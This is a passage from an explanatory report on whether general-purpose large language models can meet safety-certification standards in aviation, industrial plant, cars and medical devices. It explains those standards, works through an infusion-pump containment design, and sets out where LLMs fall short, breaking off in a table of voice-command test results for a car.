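# Can off-the-shelf large language models be certified for safety-critical use, and what assurance can take the place of certification?

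## What does it mean to certify safety-critical software, and where would a language model sit?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It moves an airliner's control surfaces, meters drugs through an infusion pump, and shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure climbs too high. Before a product containing such software goes into service, its maker often has to satisfy an authority or an accredited body. Certification is the formal finding that the product meets stated safety requirements. Assurance is a broader term for the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a safety claim, whether or not anyone certifies the product.

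Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are now used in safety-critical systems as ready-made components. A provider trains the model and supplies it for general use. An integrator builds it into a product or process and is responsible for the safety of the result. The integrator also has to fit the model into rules developed for programs that people wrote line by line.

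### What an authority certifies

Civil aviation authorities approve software as part of the aircraft or equipment it runs on, so a program has no general certificate that carries over from one aircraft to the next. On its page about aircraft software, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. It accepts software as part of a product or as part of a piece of equipment that it approves separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works in a similar way. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows an applicant to depart from the usual software standard, but the agency approves each departure for a particular product or article.

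The finding also assumes the machine is used in a particular way. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an applicant shows that a catastrophic failure is not expected in an airplane built to the approved design and operated and maintained by approved procedures. The evidence may no longer apply outside those conditions.

### The evidence that software has to bring

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. DO-178C sets objectives, lists activities that can meet them, and describes the evidence that would show they have been met. An applicant must satisfy every objective for the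 applicable level of rigour and give the FAA the underlying records on request.

Suppose an autopilot must disconnect within half a second when the pilot presses a button. Engineers turn that system requirement into a high-level software requirement, low-level requirements and finally source code, and they write tests against the requirements. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the standard, the most critical software needs links in both directions, so every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that traces back to no requirement counts as a defect in the certification evidence, even if it works perfectly.

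The certification evidence Zietsman lists includes test records, review records, analysis records, traceability data and evidence about the development process. The requirements for independent checking become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. Configuration control links all this evidence to one identified version of the software. When someone modifies approved software, the FAA expects an analysis of the change's effects and new verification of everything it could have affected.

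Other industries have their own documents, but the logic is similar. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a general version of it. Engineers identify the hazards, work out requirements that would keep the system safe in its assumed environment, and validate that those requirements really would do so. Three verification tasks follow:

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
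- Correctness: the implementation matches the specification.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

The innocuity task covers cases such as a program that needs two functions from a mathematics library but receives two hundred. All three tasks depend on a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the central tenet of the approach.

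### Integrity levels and their numbers

Standards grade the required rigour by the harm a failure could cause, so a reading light does not need the full process. These grades are generally called integrity levels. Aviation starts from "failure conditions", meaning the effects of a failure on the airplane and the people aboard. The FAA assigns each class of severity a permitted average probability.

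| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

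The last row is the well-known "ten to the minus nine", one failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the figure to the requirement that a catastrophic failure should not happen in the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. A modern type makes between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so its fleet accumulates roughly a billion hours.

This number applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, although people often quote it as a reliability target for software or for the whole airplane. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it counts any set of failures as single unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

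DO-178C has five design assurance levels, A to E, with Level A for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. The aircraft's safety assessment determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Software developed to a lower level than a new installation requires may not be reusable, even if it has a long service record. Under the FAA's 2017 guidance, an applicant may use software developed to Level 2 of an older edition of the standard in a new installation that requires Level B, C or D. If the installation requires Level A, the applicant must first upgrade the whole development baseline.

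Industrial plant, and much else that relies on programmable electronics, follows IEC 61508, an international standard with four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL belongs to a safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank overfills. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, sets out the bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
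| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column covers functions that are needed no more than about once a year. For example, an overfill valve at SIL 2 is allowed to fail to close between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the times it is needed. The right-hand column covers functions that operate often or continuously, such as braking. ISO 26262 defines a related scheme for cars, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

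Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires success on at least nine in ten of the demands that arise in real operation. IEC 61508 also sets requirements at every level for how engineers specify, design and check the function. A good language model therefore could not qualify on its success rate alone, though nine in ten may sound easy to reach.

### Why standards ask how the software was built

Rausand divides failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from ageing and stress, as when a valve corrodes or a relay burns out. Engineers can estimate how often these failures happen and install spares. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or the code, and they stop only when somebody changes the design, the procedure or whatever else contains the mistake.

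Software does not wear out, so its faults are design faults. A fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Running the same program on a second computer does not protect against such faults, since both computers will fail on the same input at the same time.

The FAA notes that engineers could traditionally find such errors in simple systems by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. In complex, integrated systems, they may be unable to list every possible state, or may need impractically many tests. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which is disciplined work on requirements, design and verification, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

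Measuring the failure rate directly cannot show that software is reliable enough for the top levels. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also concluded that testing cannot establish such low rates, whether or not the software has built-in fault tolerance. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

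Evidence about process is indirect, and the standards have not always explained why it should work. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation standard, gives little or no rationale for how a particular objective contributes to safety. The best argument for the method is probably the safety record of commercial aircraft, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite in support of assurance and certification. That record was achieved with software whose developers could say why each part was there, and this property matters when considering a language model.

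### How a language model works

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them.

Training starts from more or less random weights. The provider runs text through the model and, at each position, compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. The error at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the error is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards the provider usually trains the model further on example answers, human ratings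 of its answers, and tasks such as programming where a computer can score the result.

Engineers building a language model choose the data, the training method and the tests, and the model's behaviour emerges from these. Nobody writes a requirement for a particular behaviour and then codes it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that all machine learning of this kind rests on the hope that a system that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones.

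Producing an answer involves chance as well. The model assigns each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, controls how likely less probable tokens are to be chosen. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

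Suppose the text so far reads "The relief valve is" and, at temperature *T* = 1, the model assigns 90% to "open", 8% to "closed" and 2% to "stuck". About one run in twelve will continue with "closed", and the rest of the text will build on that word. Halving the temperature raises "open" to roughly 99.2% and lowers "closed" to 0.8%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely word. These percentages describe how likely each word is in such a text, not the state of the valve, so a false word can have a probability close to 100%.

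Zietsman notes that a fixed model need not give the same output for identical input, because its output is sampled, and this undermines the usual practice of repeating a test to confirm a result. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, although small rounding differences between runs can still change the output when two options are almost equally likely. Even at zero temperature, a harmless rewording of the question may produce a different answer.

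### How an integrator buys one

Integrators get models in two main ways. Many providers keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an interface. The integrator's software sends text over a network and gets text back, but the integrator never holds the weights. Because the provider can alter or retire the model, the integrator depends on the provider for version pinning, which fixes the exact model version in use so that it cannot change without notice.

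Other providers publish the weights for download. The integrator can then run a private copy, freeze it, test it for as long as the budget lasts, and train it further on its own data. But the integrator can learn very little from several hundred billion numbers about how the model came to behave as it does, and providers seldom release the full training data and development records.

Either way, the result is off-the-shelf software, a ready-made product that the buyer did not specify and whose development the buyer does not control. Safety standards have long included conditions for accepting such software, and those conditions were written with products like operating systems in mind.

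### Three uses: operational, advisory and engineering

How much evidence a model needs depends on what it is used for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* contrasts software that supports operational planning with software that could directly influence control of the aircraft. For language models, it helps to distinguish three kinds of use.

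In operational use, the model's output takes effect without a person checking it first. For example, a language model in a delivery vehicle might turn a dispatcher's spoken instruction into a route and a command to set off. The model is then part of the product being certified, and the worst outcome a wrong command could cause determines the integrity level, unless another part of the vehicle can block that command.

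In advisory use, a person makes the final decision. For example, a model might read a patient's notes and propose a drug dose, which a doctor accepts, changes or rejects. The safety claim then depends on both the software and how likely the doctor is to notice a wrong dose. If the doctor approves every suggestion without reading it, the system is effectively operational, because the model is deciding the dose.

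In engineering use, the model helps to build another system by drafting its code, tests or hazard analysis. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) finds that "vibe coding", or accepting model-written code with minimal review, has no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. It proposes a pipeline in which a language model only drafts Java code, and a chain of formal tools determines, by mathematical proof and similar methods, whether the draft passes. The developer never has to read the formal models. The paper claims that the pipeline produces evidence of a kind the standards recognise. Such evidence is still well short of certification, and the paper calls it a step in that direction.

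Some engineers think that certification hardly concerns a language model that is used to develop a system but not deployed in it. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a proposal for using language models in systems engineering, argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. That is a fair account of existing practice, but it means that all the assurance has to come from the verification. An integrator who wants to skip the full check must instead qualify the tool by showing that engineers can trust it enough to use its output without that check.

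A language model can cause serious errors even when it is used only to engineer the product and is not part of it. A fault in generated code that gets through checking goes into every unit shipped. An omission from a hazard analysis may be even harder to find. If the model leaves out a hazard and the reviewer does not notice, nobody writes a requirement or a test for it, and the traceability records still look complete.

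## On what terms do safety standards accept off-the-shelf software?

Safety-critical products often contain software that their makers bought ready-made. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study* (Krodel, 2001) surveyed avionics, nuclear power, medical devices, space systems and elevators for the FAA. The main off-the-shelf components in use were operating systems and compiler libraries (ready-written routines that become part of a finished program).

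An elevator company that buys an operating system saves years of work, but it may not get the requirements, design records and test results that an assessor would normally ask for. The vendor may never have produced them, or may refuse to share them for competitive reasons. As Krodel describes the regulator's position, an authority must then reject the product or find another basis for accepting it. Any other basis has to give as much confidence as the normal process. If authorities accepted an easier method as equal, developers of new software would soon abandon the normal process too.

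### Aviation: filling gaps in the records

Section 2.5.3 of DO-178C requires off-the-shelf software to meet the same objectives as software written for the aircraft. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows this section as unchanged from the 1992 edition. If the vendor's life-cycle data (the requirements, design, test and other development records) has gaps, the applicant has to fill them. Section 12.1.4, on upgrading a development baseline, and section 12.3.4, on service history, can help.

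Engineers can fill a gap by reverse engineering the software. They work back from the code to the requirements and design it appears to implement, then review and test the code against them. Krodel lists this among the more popular techniques, along with service history, wrappers and partitioning. A wrapper is new code around the purchased component that lets through only permitted requests and results. Partitioning, covered in section 2.4.1 of DO-178C, keeps components apart so that a fault in one cannot corrupt another's memory or use up its processor time. If software enforces the partition, that software needs the same level of rigour as the most critical component it protects.

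The gaps matter less where a failure would do less harm. Krodel found that typical off-the-shelf components suit Levels C and D better than Levels A and B, which require more independent checking and strict structural testing, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. According to the FAA comparison, DO-178C dropped the objectives for developing low-level requirements and source code at Level D, where a failure would have only a minor effect. An applicant at that level can treat a purchased component almost as a closed box, but someone still has to write high-level requirements for it and test it against them.

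Service history means using a product's past operation as evidence. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, list seven factors that determine whether it is acceptable under DO-178C:

- how well the vendor controlled the software's versions and configuration
- how effectively users and the vendor reported problems
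- how stable and mature the software is
- how closely the earlier operating environment matches the new one
- how long the software has been in service
- how often errors actually occurred
- what effect modifications had

These factors exclude a lot of operating experience. Millions of hours of office use would earn a popular database little credit if nobody logged the crashes or noted which version crashed. The applicant must also show that earlier use exercised the functions the aircraft needs, in every operating mode and with the relevant combinations of inputs. Any part of the software that nobody used during that time earns no credit. A change to the software or its hardware can invalidate the earlier history. The applicant must also explain any rising trend in problem reports.

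DO-178C sets no fixed length of service history. The amount needed depends on the software level, the safety objectives, the differences between the earlier and intended operating environments, and the other evidence available. ED-153, a European guideline for ground-based air navigation software, does give figures, which Mutuel and colleagues compare with DO-178C. It calls for at least a year (8,760 hours) without failure at its second-highest assurance level and six months at its third-highest, and it excludes service history at the highest. Periods like these are far too short to demonstrate a very low failure rate statistically. In any case, DO-178C does not allow an applicant to rely on service history in isolation from the rest of the development process.

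Few applicants use service history as evidence. Mutuel and colleagues worked through the decisions an applicant would face under the current guidance, and most paths led the applicant to discard the service history. The records usually lack enough detail because vendors and operators seldom collect data with later certification in mind.

### Industrial plant and cars: three routes and two

IEC 61508, the standard for industrial plant, covers existing software in its third part. An integrator that wants to reuse such software in a safety function has three routes:

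- **Compliant development.** The developer followed IEC 61508 from the start and has the records to show it.
- **Proven in use.** The software has a narrow, clearly specified function, and documented experience under similar conditions shows that dangerous systematic faults are sufficiently unlikely.
- **Assessment of non-compliant development.** The developer followed some other process, and the integrator assembles the missing evidence afterwards.

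The assessment route requires a great deal of work. The integrator must write requirements for the new use as precisely as it would for new software, and document the design in enough detail to show that it meets them. It needs evidence of systematic review and testing across all parts of the design and code. It must also show that functions the product does not need cannot interfere with safety, identify the credible ways the software could fail, and add protection against them. On every route, the integrator needs a safety manual stating the configuration and conditions under which the claims about the software hold.

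ISO 26262 has two comparable provisions for cars, both in Part 8. The first is qualification of a software component, such as a purchased mathematics library. The integrator specifies what the component must do, how it is configured, how it connects to other software, and how to work around each known fault. Tests must then show that the component meets this specification, including when it receives faulty inputs or runs into abnormal conditions. The qualification applies only to the unchanged component in that use.

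The second provision is the proven-in-use argument, which relies on field data. A carmaker reusing a braking component has to show that the component and its use in the new car are close enough to the old ones. It also has to show that its field monitoring would have detected safety-related incidents, and that these stayed within limits, which are stricter at higher integrity levels. Strong sales would not be enough, since drivers may never report a brief fault that clears when the car restarts.

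### Medical devices: software of unknown provenance

Medical device software follows IEC 62304, a standard for software life-cycle processes, which uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. According to the definition quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, SOUP is either generally available software that was not developed for use in the medical device or previously developed software without adequate records of its development. A company's own old code can therefore be SOUP if the records are missing.

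Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, set out the manufacturer's duties by clause:

| Clause of IEC 62304 | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| 5.1.5 | Plans how to integrate the SOUP and test it in the device |
| 5.1.7 | Plans the risk management for it |
| 5.3.3 and 5.3.4 | Specifies its functional and performance requirements and the hardware it needs |
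| 7.1.3 | Evaluates the faults its maintainer publishes for any effect on safety |
| 7.4.1 and 7.4.2 | Manages the risks that changes to it create |

The manufacturer also keeps a register of all the SOUP in the product. These duties are lighter than DO-178C's in that the manufacturer does not have to audit the supplier or reconstruct the development records. It has to specify and test only the functions that the device uses, such as reading the disk, reaching the network or running several programs at once, rather than everything the SOUP can do. The Johner Institute says that specifying and testing everything would be unlikely to succeed for an operating system. Most of the safety argument then depends on finding out what could go wrong and controlling it.

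Stirbu and colleagues propose also treating third-party machine-learning models as SOUP. In their view, a model technically qualifies whether it arrives as a software library, a remote service or data that the device loads while running. They would also require the developer to document the model's input data, algorithm design and output decisions in enough detail for the manufacturer to control the risks.

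### The FDA: control passes to the vendor, responsibility does not

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. According to its guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software generally gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose a different approach that satisfies the law.

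For every off-the-shelf component, the FDA recommends a description, a risk assessment, test plans and results, and a current list of defects. The description includes the exact version, release date and patches, why the software suits the device, and its expected design limitations. If the manufacturer allows several versions, it should validate the device with each one. Ideally, the device should check at start-up that the software has the correct title, version and configuration, and otherwise warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. Even a small change to a component can introduce unknown logic paths, so the FDA recommends retesting the whole system after a change.

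The FDA expects more, which it calls Enhanced documentation, where a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. This includes assurance that the vendor's development methods were appropriate and sufficient for this use. The manufacturer also has to show how it would keep the software working if the vendor changed it or stopped supporting it. A vendor that wants to keep its methods confidential can file the details directly with the FDA in a device master file, which the agency can review without the manufacturer seeing it.

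If the manufacturer cannot obtain any such assurance, the software may be unsuitable under the guidance when the risk that remains after protective measures is also unacceptable. Protective measures that make the remaining risk acceptable can therefore make up for a vendor that reveals nothing. The Johner Institute expects many manufacturers to need this option, because much off-the-shelf software cannot meet the Enhanced requirements.

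The FDA sets the documentation level for the device as a whole, based on its risks before protective measures are added, so those measures do not lower the level. The same level applies to each off-the-shelf component. In one FDA example, software screens images of the retina for disease. A false result could lead to serious harm, so the cloud platform and operating systems that the software runs on also require Enhanced documentation.

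### One infusion pump, two operating systems

A hospital infusion pump can deliver a strong painkiller into a patient's vein. If the motor runs too fast, the patient may stop breathing. The software that controls the motor needs an operating system to run it every ten milliseconds and keep other programs out of its memory.

The manufacturer could buy a real-time operating system, which is designed to start each task within a guaranteed time. Some vendors sell these systems with a package of certification evidence, which contains requirements, design documents, tests, coverage measurements, a list of open problems and a safety manual. Krodel reported in 2001 that several vendors had already begun work on operating systems ready for DO-178B.

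Even with the package, the manufacturer has to use the version and the type of processor that the evidence covers, follow the safety manual, and test its own dose-control software. If the package covers task scheduling and memory protection but not the file system, and the pump stores a record of each dose in a file, the manufacturer must find other evidence for the file system or move the record-keeping somewhere else. A vendor's claim that the system is "certified" to IEC 62304 adds less assurance than it seems to. The Johner Institute warns that IEC 62304 is a process standard, so a certificate of compliance with it gives no information about the quality of a product.

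The hospital also wants a large touchscreen, a network connection and a searchable list of drugs. A general-purpose operating system, like those on office computers, provides all of these cheaply. The FDA objects to such systems in medical devices because their developers design them for settings where people tolerate more errors, and because their many unused functions add complexity and chances for a fault.

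The manufacturer can still use one by isolating it from the motor. The general-purpose system runs the touchscreen on one processor, and a small controller on a separate processor runs the motor. The touchscreen can only send the controller a requested flow rate. The design then has to deal with everything the touchscreen might do wrong:

- If it sends a garbled message or a rate above the safe maximum for the drug, the controller rejects the request.
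- If it freezes, the controller keeps to the last confirmed rate and sounds an alarm.
- If the nurse enters 5 millilitres per hour and it sends 50, the request may still be below the maximum, so a range check would not catch the error. The controller therefore shows the rate it received on its own small display and waits for the nurse to press a button wired directly to it.

The wrong but plausible rate is the hardest case, because a design that handled only crashes and absurd values would not protect the patient from it. With the extra display, the manufacturer can argue that no touchscreen fault will change the flow unless the nurse confirms a wrong number that is plainly visible.

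The manufacturer still has to record the version of the touchscreen's general-purpose operating system, review its defects and test the functions the pump uses. Under the FDA guidance, the operating system inherits the pump's Enhanced documentation level. But the manufacturer can justify using it by arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, without showing how the vendor wrote millions of lines of code. The strongest evidence is now needed for the controller, its software and anything both processors share, such as a power supply.

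### Five conditions common to all

Aviation standards rely most on development evidence, while IEC 62304 relies more on risk control in the finished device. But five conditions recur across the standards, and an integrator can apply them to any purchased software.

1. **A specified function.** The integrator can state what the software must do in this product, precisely enough for a test to show whether it does. The statement need cover only the functions in use, but the integrator also has to keep the unused ones from causing harm.
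2. **A fixed version.** The evidence applies to one identified version in one configuration. An update that arrives without the integrator's knowledge breaks this condition even if it repairs a fault, because nobody has checked what else it changed.
3. **Known faults.** The integrator can obtain a current list of defects and judge whether each one matters in the product. This depends on the first condition, since a defect is a departure from specified behaviour.
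4. **Relevant history or development evidence.** Either the records show that the developer built and checked the software with enough rigour, or the same software has a documented record of similar use. Popularity alone satisfies neither.
5. **Containment where these are missing.** Something outside the software prevents its faults from causing harm. The integrator has little basis for ruling out any particular fault, so the protection has to work against plausible wrong outputs as well as obvious failures, and it needs evidence of its own.

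## Which of those terms can a general-purpose language model not meet?

A general-purpose language model fails the first four of the five conditions for off-the-shelf software, at least in part, and makes the fifth harder to meet. Some of these failures are problems of access, where the evidence exists or could be produced, but the provider keeps the model on its own servers and does not share its records. Integrators can reduce these problems by choosing a model with published weights, running it on their own computers and configuring it to give repeatable output.

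Other failures come from the way training produces behaviour, and would remain even if the provider handed over everything it had. An integrator can negotiate for records or buy servers, but neither will supply a requirement that nobody wrote.

### A specified function

A purchased square-root routine has an obvious specification. For any non-negative number *x*, it must return a result whose square lies within a stated distance of *x*, and a test program can check this thousands of times a second. A model that summarises patients' notes has no comparable specification. Doctors understand "include everything clinically relevant", but two of them may disagree about whether a given summary does so.

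The provider's documentation does not fill the gap. In its 2025 standard business contract, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to their documentation in all material respects, but does not guarantee that they will meet the customer's requirements.

An integrator can write its own specification if it narrows the model's task. If the model only has to choose one of eight vehicle commands, engineers can list every permitted output and agree on the right one for most test sentences. But the input can still be anything a driver might say, so the specification covers the outputs much better than the conditions for choosing each one.

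Under European medical device rules, a manufacturer first states the device's intended use, then works out the risks from it. A general-purpose language model is hard to keep to one narrow use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a model that reads chest X-rays and notes to help family doctors refer patients with suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer, another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers both. The device now has a use and a patient group that the manufacturer never assessed.

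Their example concerns models with extra medical training, so specialising the model does not solve the problem. Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers use the likely users, hazards and uses to derive an intended use they can defend. A manufacturer could also remove the free-text box and send the same fixed question every time, but the model would lose much of the flexibility that made it attractive.

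Integrators often write the intended behaviour into a system prompt, which the model receives with every input. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, connect this practice with "value specification", a method suggested in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. They consider it untested in safety-critical settings and, like Bloomfield and Rushby, compare it to a fox guarding the henhouse. An instruction in the prompt makes some outputs less likely but does not rule them out, so it cannot supply the missing specification. This problem is inherent in general-purpose models, though a narrow task and a restricted interface can reduce it.

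### A fixed version

Under the same contract, OpenAI may update its services periodically, and it promises notice only when an update materially reduces their functionality. An update that changes which drug questions the model gets wrong might not require notice. An integrator can avoid this problem by downloading a model's weights instead of using a hosted service. It can then freeze the file and have the device check at start-up that no bit has changed.

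A model with frozen weights can still give different outputs for the same input, even at zero temperature, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10¹⁶ first and then adding 1 gives 1.

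A provider's servers normally process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. That can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and this choice affects the rest of the answer. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on how many requests other customers are sending. An integrator with its own hardware can get identical output for identical input by fixing the batch size and using software that always adds in the same order, though this usually makes the model slower.

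Repeatability helps engineers reproduce a failure, but it gives them little evidence about inputs they have not tried. Suppose a model gives the right dose for "a man weighing 80 kg" and the wrong one for "male patient, 80 kg". A deterministic set-up will repeat both answers every time. An ordinary dose calculator would put the number 80 into the same formula for both records, so a tester could argue from a few weights to the rest of the range. A language model has no such formula for the tester to point to. Its sensitivity to wording is a problem of kind rather than degree, and deterministic inference does not remove it.

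St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues reviewed their checklist in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* against YY/T 1833.5, China's standard for pre-trained models in medical devices. Under the checklist, a provider should declare that repeated runs on the same test data give consistent results, with identical or similar values for numbers and the same meaning for text. Someone must therefore judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which is hard to automate for a clinical report.

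### Known faults

IEC 62304 requires a medical device manufacturer to evaluate the faults that a component's maintainer publishes. A useful fault report might identify the trigger, the effect and the versions affected, such as a timer that stops after 49 days of continuous running in versions 4.1 to 4.3. The maker of an infusion pump can then work out whether the pump will ever run that long, and schedule weekly restarts if necessary.

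Providers of language models mostly publish test scores. If a model answers 2% of a set of drug questions wrongly, the integrator knows roughly how often it fails on that set, but not which patients are in danger. The integrator can collect wrong answers of its own, but each one documents a single input, and nobody can say which similar inputs would also fail. Without a specification, people can also disagree about whether an answer is a defect at all.

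Repairs are uncertain too, because further training on the correct answer adjusts weights that the model also uses for other answers. With ordinary code, a programmer can correct one line and trace what else depends on it. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that further training on seemingly harmless data can have unintended consequences. They also note that researchers disagree about hallucination, in which a model produces confident but false statements. Some think developers can manage it, while others regard it as inherent in the technology.

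Providers could do more, for example by publishing reproducible failures for each version and keeping old entries open until somebody had retested them. That would solve the access problem, but the integrator would still only have a list of example failures, and IEC 62304 was written for lists of faults.

### Development evidence and service history

Engineers can trace a requirement for a conventional program to particular lines of code. In a language model, no identifiable set of weights implements a requirement such as never recommending ibuprofen to a patient with kidney failure, even if the training text included that warning thousands of times. The weights involved also help the model write poetry and translate Spanish.

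Tracing in the other direction is no easier. If a general-purpose model were used for a single medical purpose, almost everything it can do would count as untraceable under DO-178C. Publishing the weights does not solve this. Researchers can then examine every number in the model, but Feakins and colleagues report that attempts to interpret how language models work internally have had generally limited success.

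A general-purpose language model also cannot meet the requirements for structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, for a related reason. At Level C, DO-178C requires tests to reach every statement. Level B also requires them to produce both outcomes of every decision, and Level A requires them to show that each condition within a decision can independently affect its outcome. For a rule that rejects any flow rate above the maximum, one test above the limit and one below it cover both outcomes.

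The program that runs a language model repeats a few operations, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so a single question can exercise nearly all of the code that computes an answer. If an engineer replaced a simple model's trained weights with random numbers, the answers would turn into gibberish, but the coverage report could stay the same. The report is useful evidence about the surrounding program, which engineers can develop to any standard they like, but it contains no information about the learned behaviour.

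Engineers could instead measure the percentage of the model's internal units that the tests activate. But an active unit does not correspond to a decision that anyone specified, so 100% would not mean that the tests had covered the model's behaviour.

An assessor might want to see the training data more than any other part of the development record, but providers usually keep most of it private. Public text contains falsehoods that a model might absorb, and St John Lynch and colleagues give the example of the claim that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Private training data also makes test scores harder to trust, because the integrator cannot rule out that the model saw the test questions during training.

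Both concerns are partly a problem of access, because disclosure would help with them. But St John Lynch and colleagues accept that the data is too large for anyone to inspect in full, and clean data would not show what the model had learned from it. A carmaker could once require a supplier of machine learning to follow an agreed process from data collection to final testing. As Feakins and colleagues point out, a model not built for cars may not have gone through such a process.

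Existing service history is not sufficient evidence either. Popular models are heavily used, but the provider holds the logs, and users don't report errors they don't notice. Much of that use is also very different from the planned use. An integrator could build its own record by running a frozen local copy alongside the existing process and logging every disagreement. That would give valid evidence for one version and one use, but it might take years.

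### Containment and response time

An integrator can still provide containment because it comes from outside the model. Containing a language model is harder because its wrong answers tend to be fluent and plausible, such as a request for 50 millilitres an hour when the nurse entered 5.

A second language model used to check the first may make the same errors. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, warn that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations. Suppose the first model gives a wrong answer once in 100 requests. If the checker fails independently and misses one wrong answer in 100, a wrong answer gets through once in 10,000 requests. If the checker makes the same error whenever the first model is wrong, the rate stays at one in 100. An integrator that cannot see either model's training data has little basis for deciding which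 figure applies.

A protective design also has to cope with answers that arrive late. Ignoring overheads, the delay is

*t* = *t*_wait + *t*_read + *n* × *t*_token

where *t*_wait is the time spent on the network and in the provider's queue, *t*_read is the time the model needs to process the input, *n* is the number of tokens it generates and *t*_token is the time per token. The integrator does not know *n* in advance. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token command takes 0.4 seconds to generate. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, as many recent models do to improve their answers, it needs another 40 seconds.

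Local hosting removes the provider's queue, and a cap on *n* limits the computation. With dedicated hardware, an integrator can measure and defend a maximum delay. The lack of a time limit therefore comes mainly from how the model is accessed. But a cap can cut off an answer before the useful part, so the rest of the system needs a safe action for when no usable answer arrives.

### Thirty spoken commands to a car

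Talk2Drive is an open-source research system for controlling a vehicle by voice. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes the driver's words. A language model receives the transcript and a prompt describing the driving situation, then selects a script that operates the vehicle.

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested this system with four models. They spoke 30 commands to each model through a laptop microphone, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, with memory of earlier runs switched off. They recorded the delays and compared each chosen script with the one selected by a simple keyword rule.

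| Model | Mean delay | Worst delay | Agreement with the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
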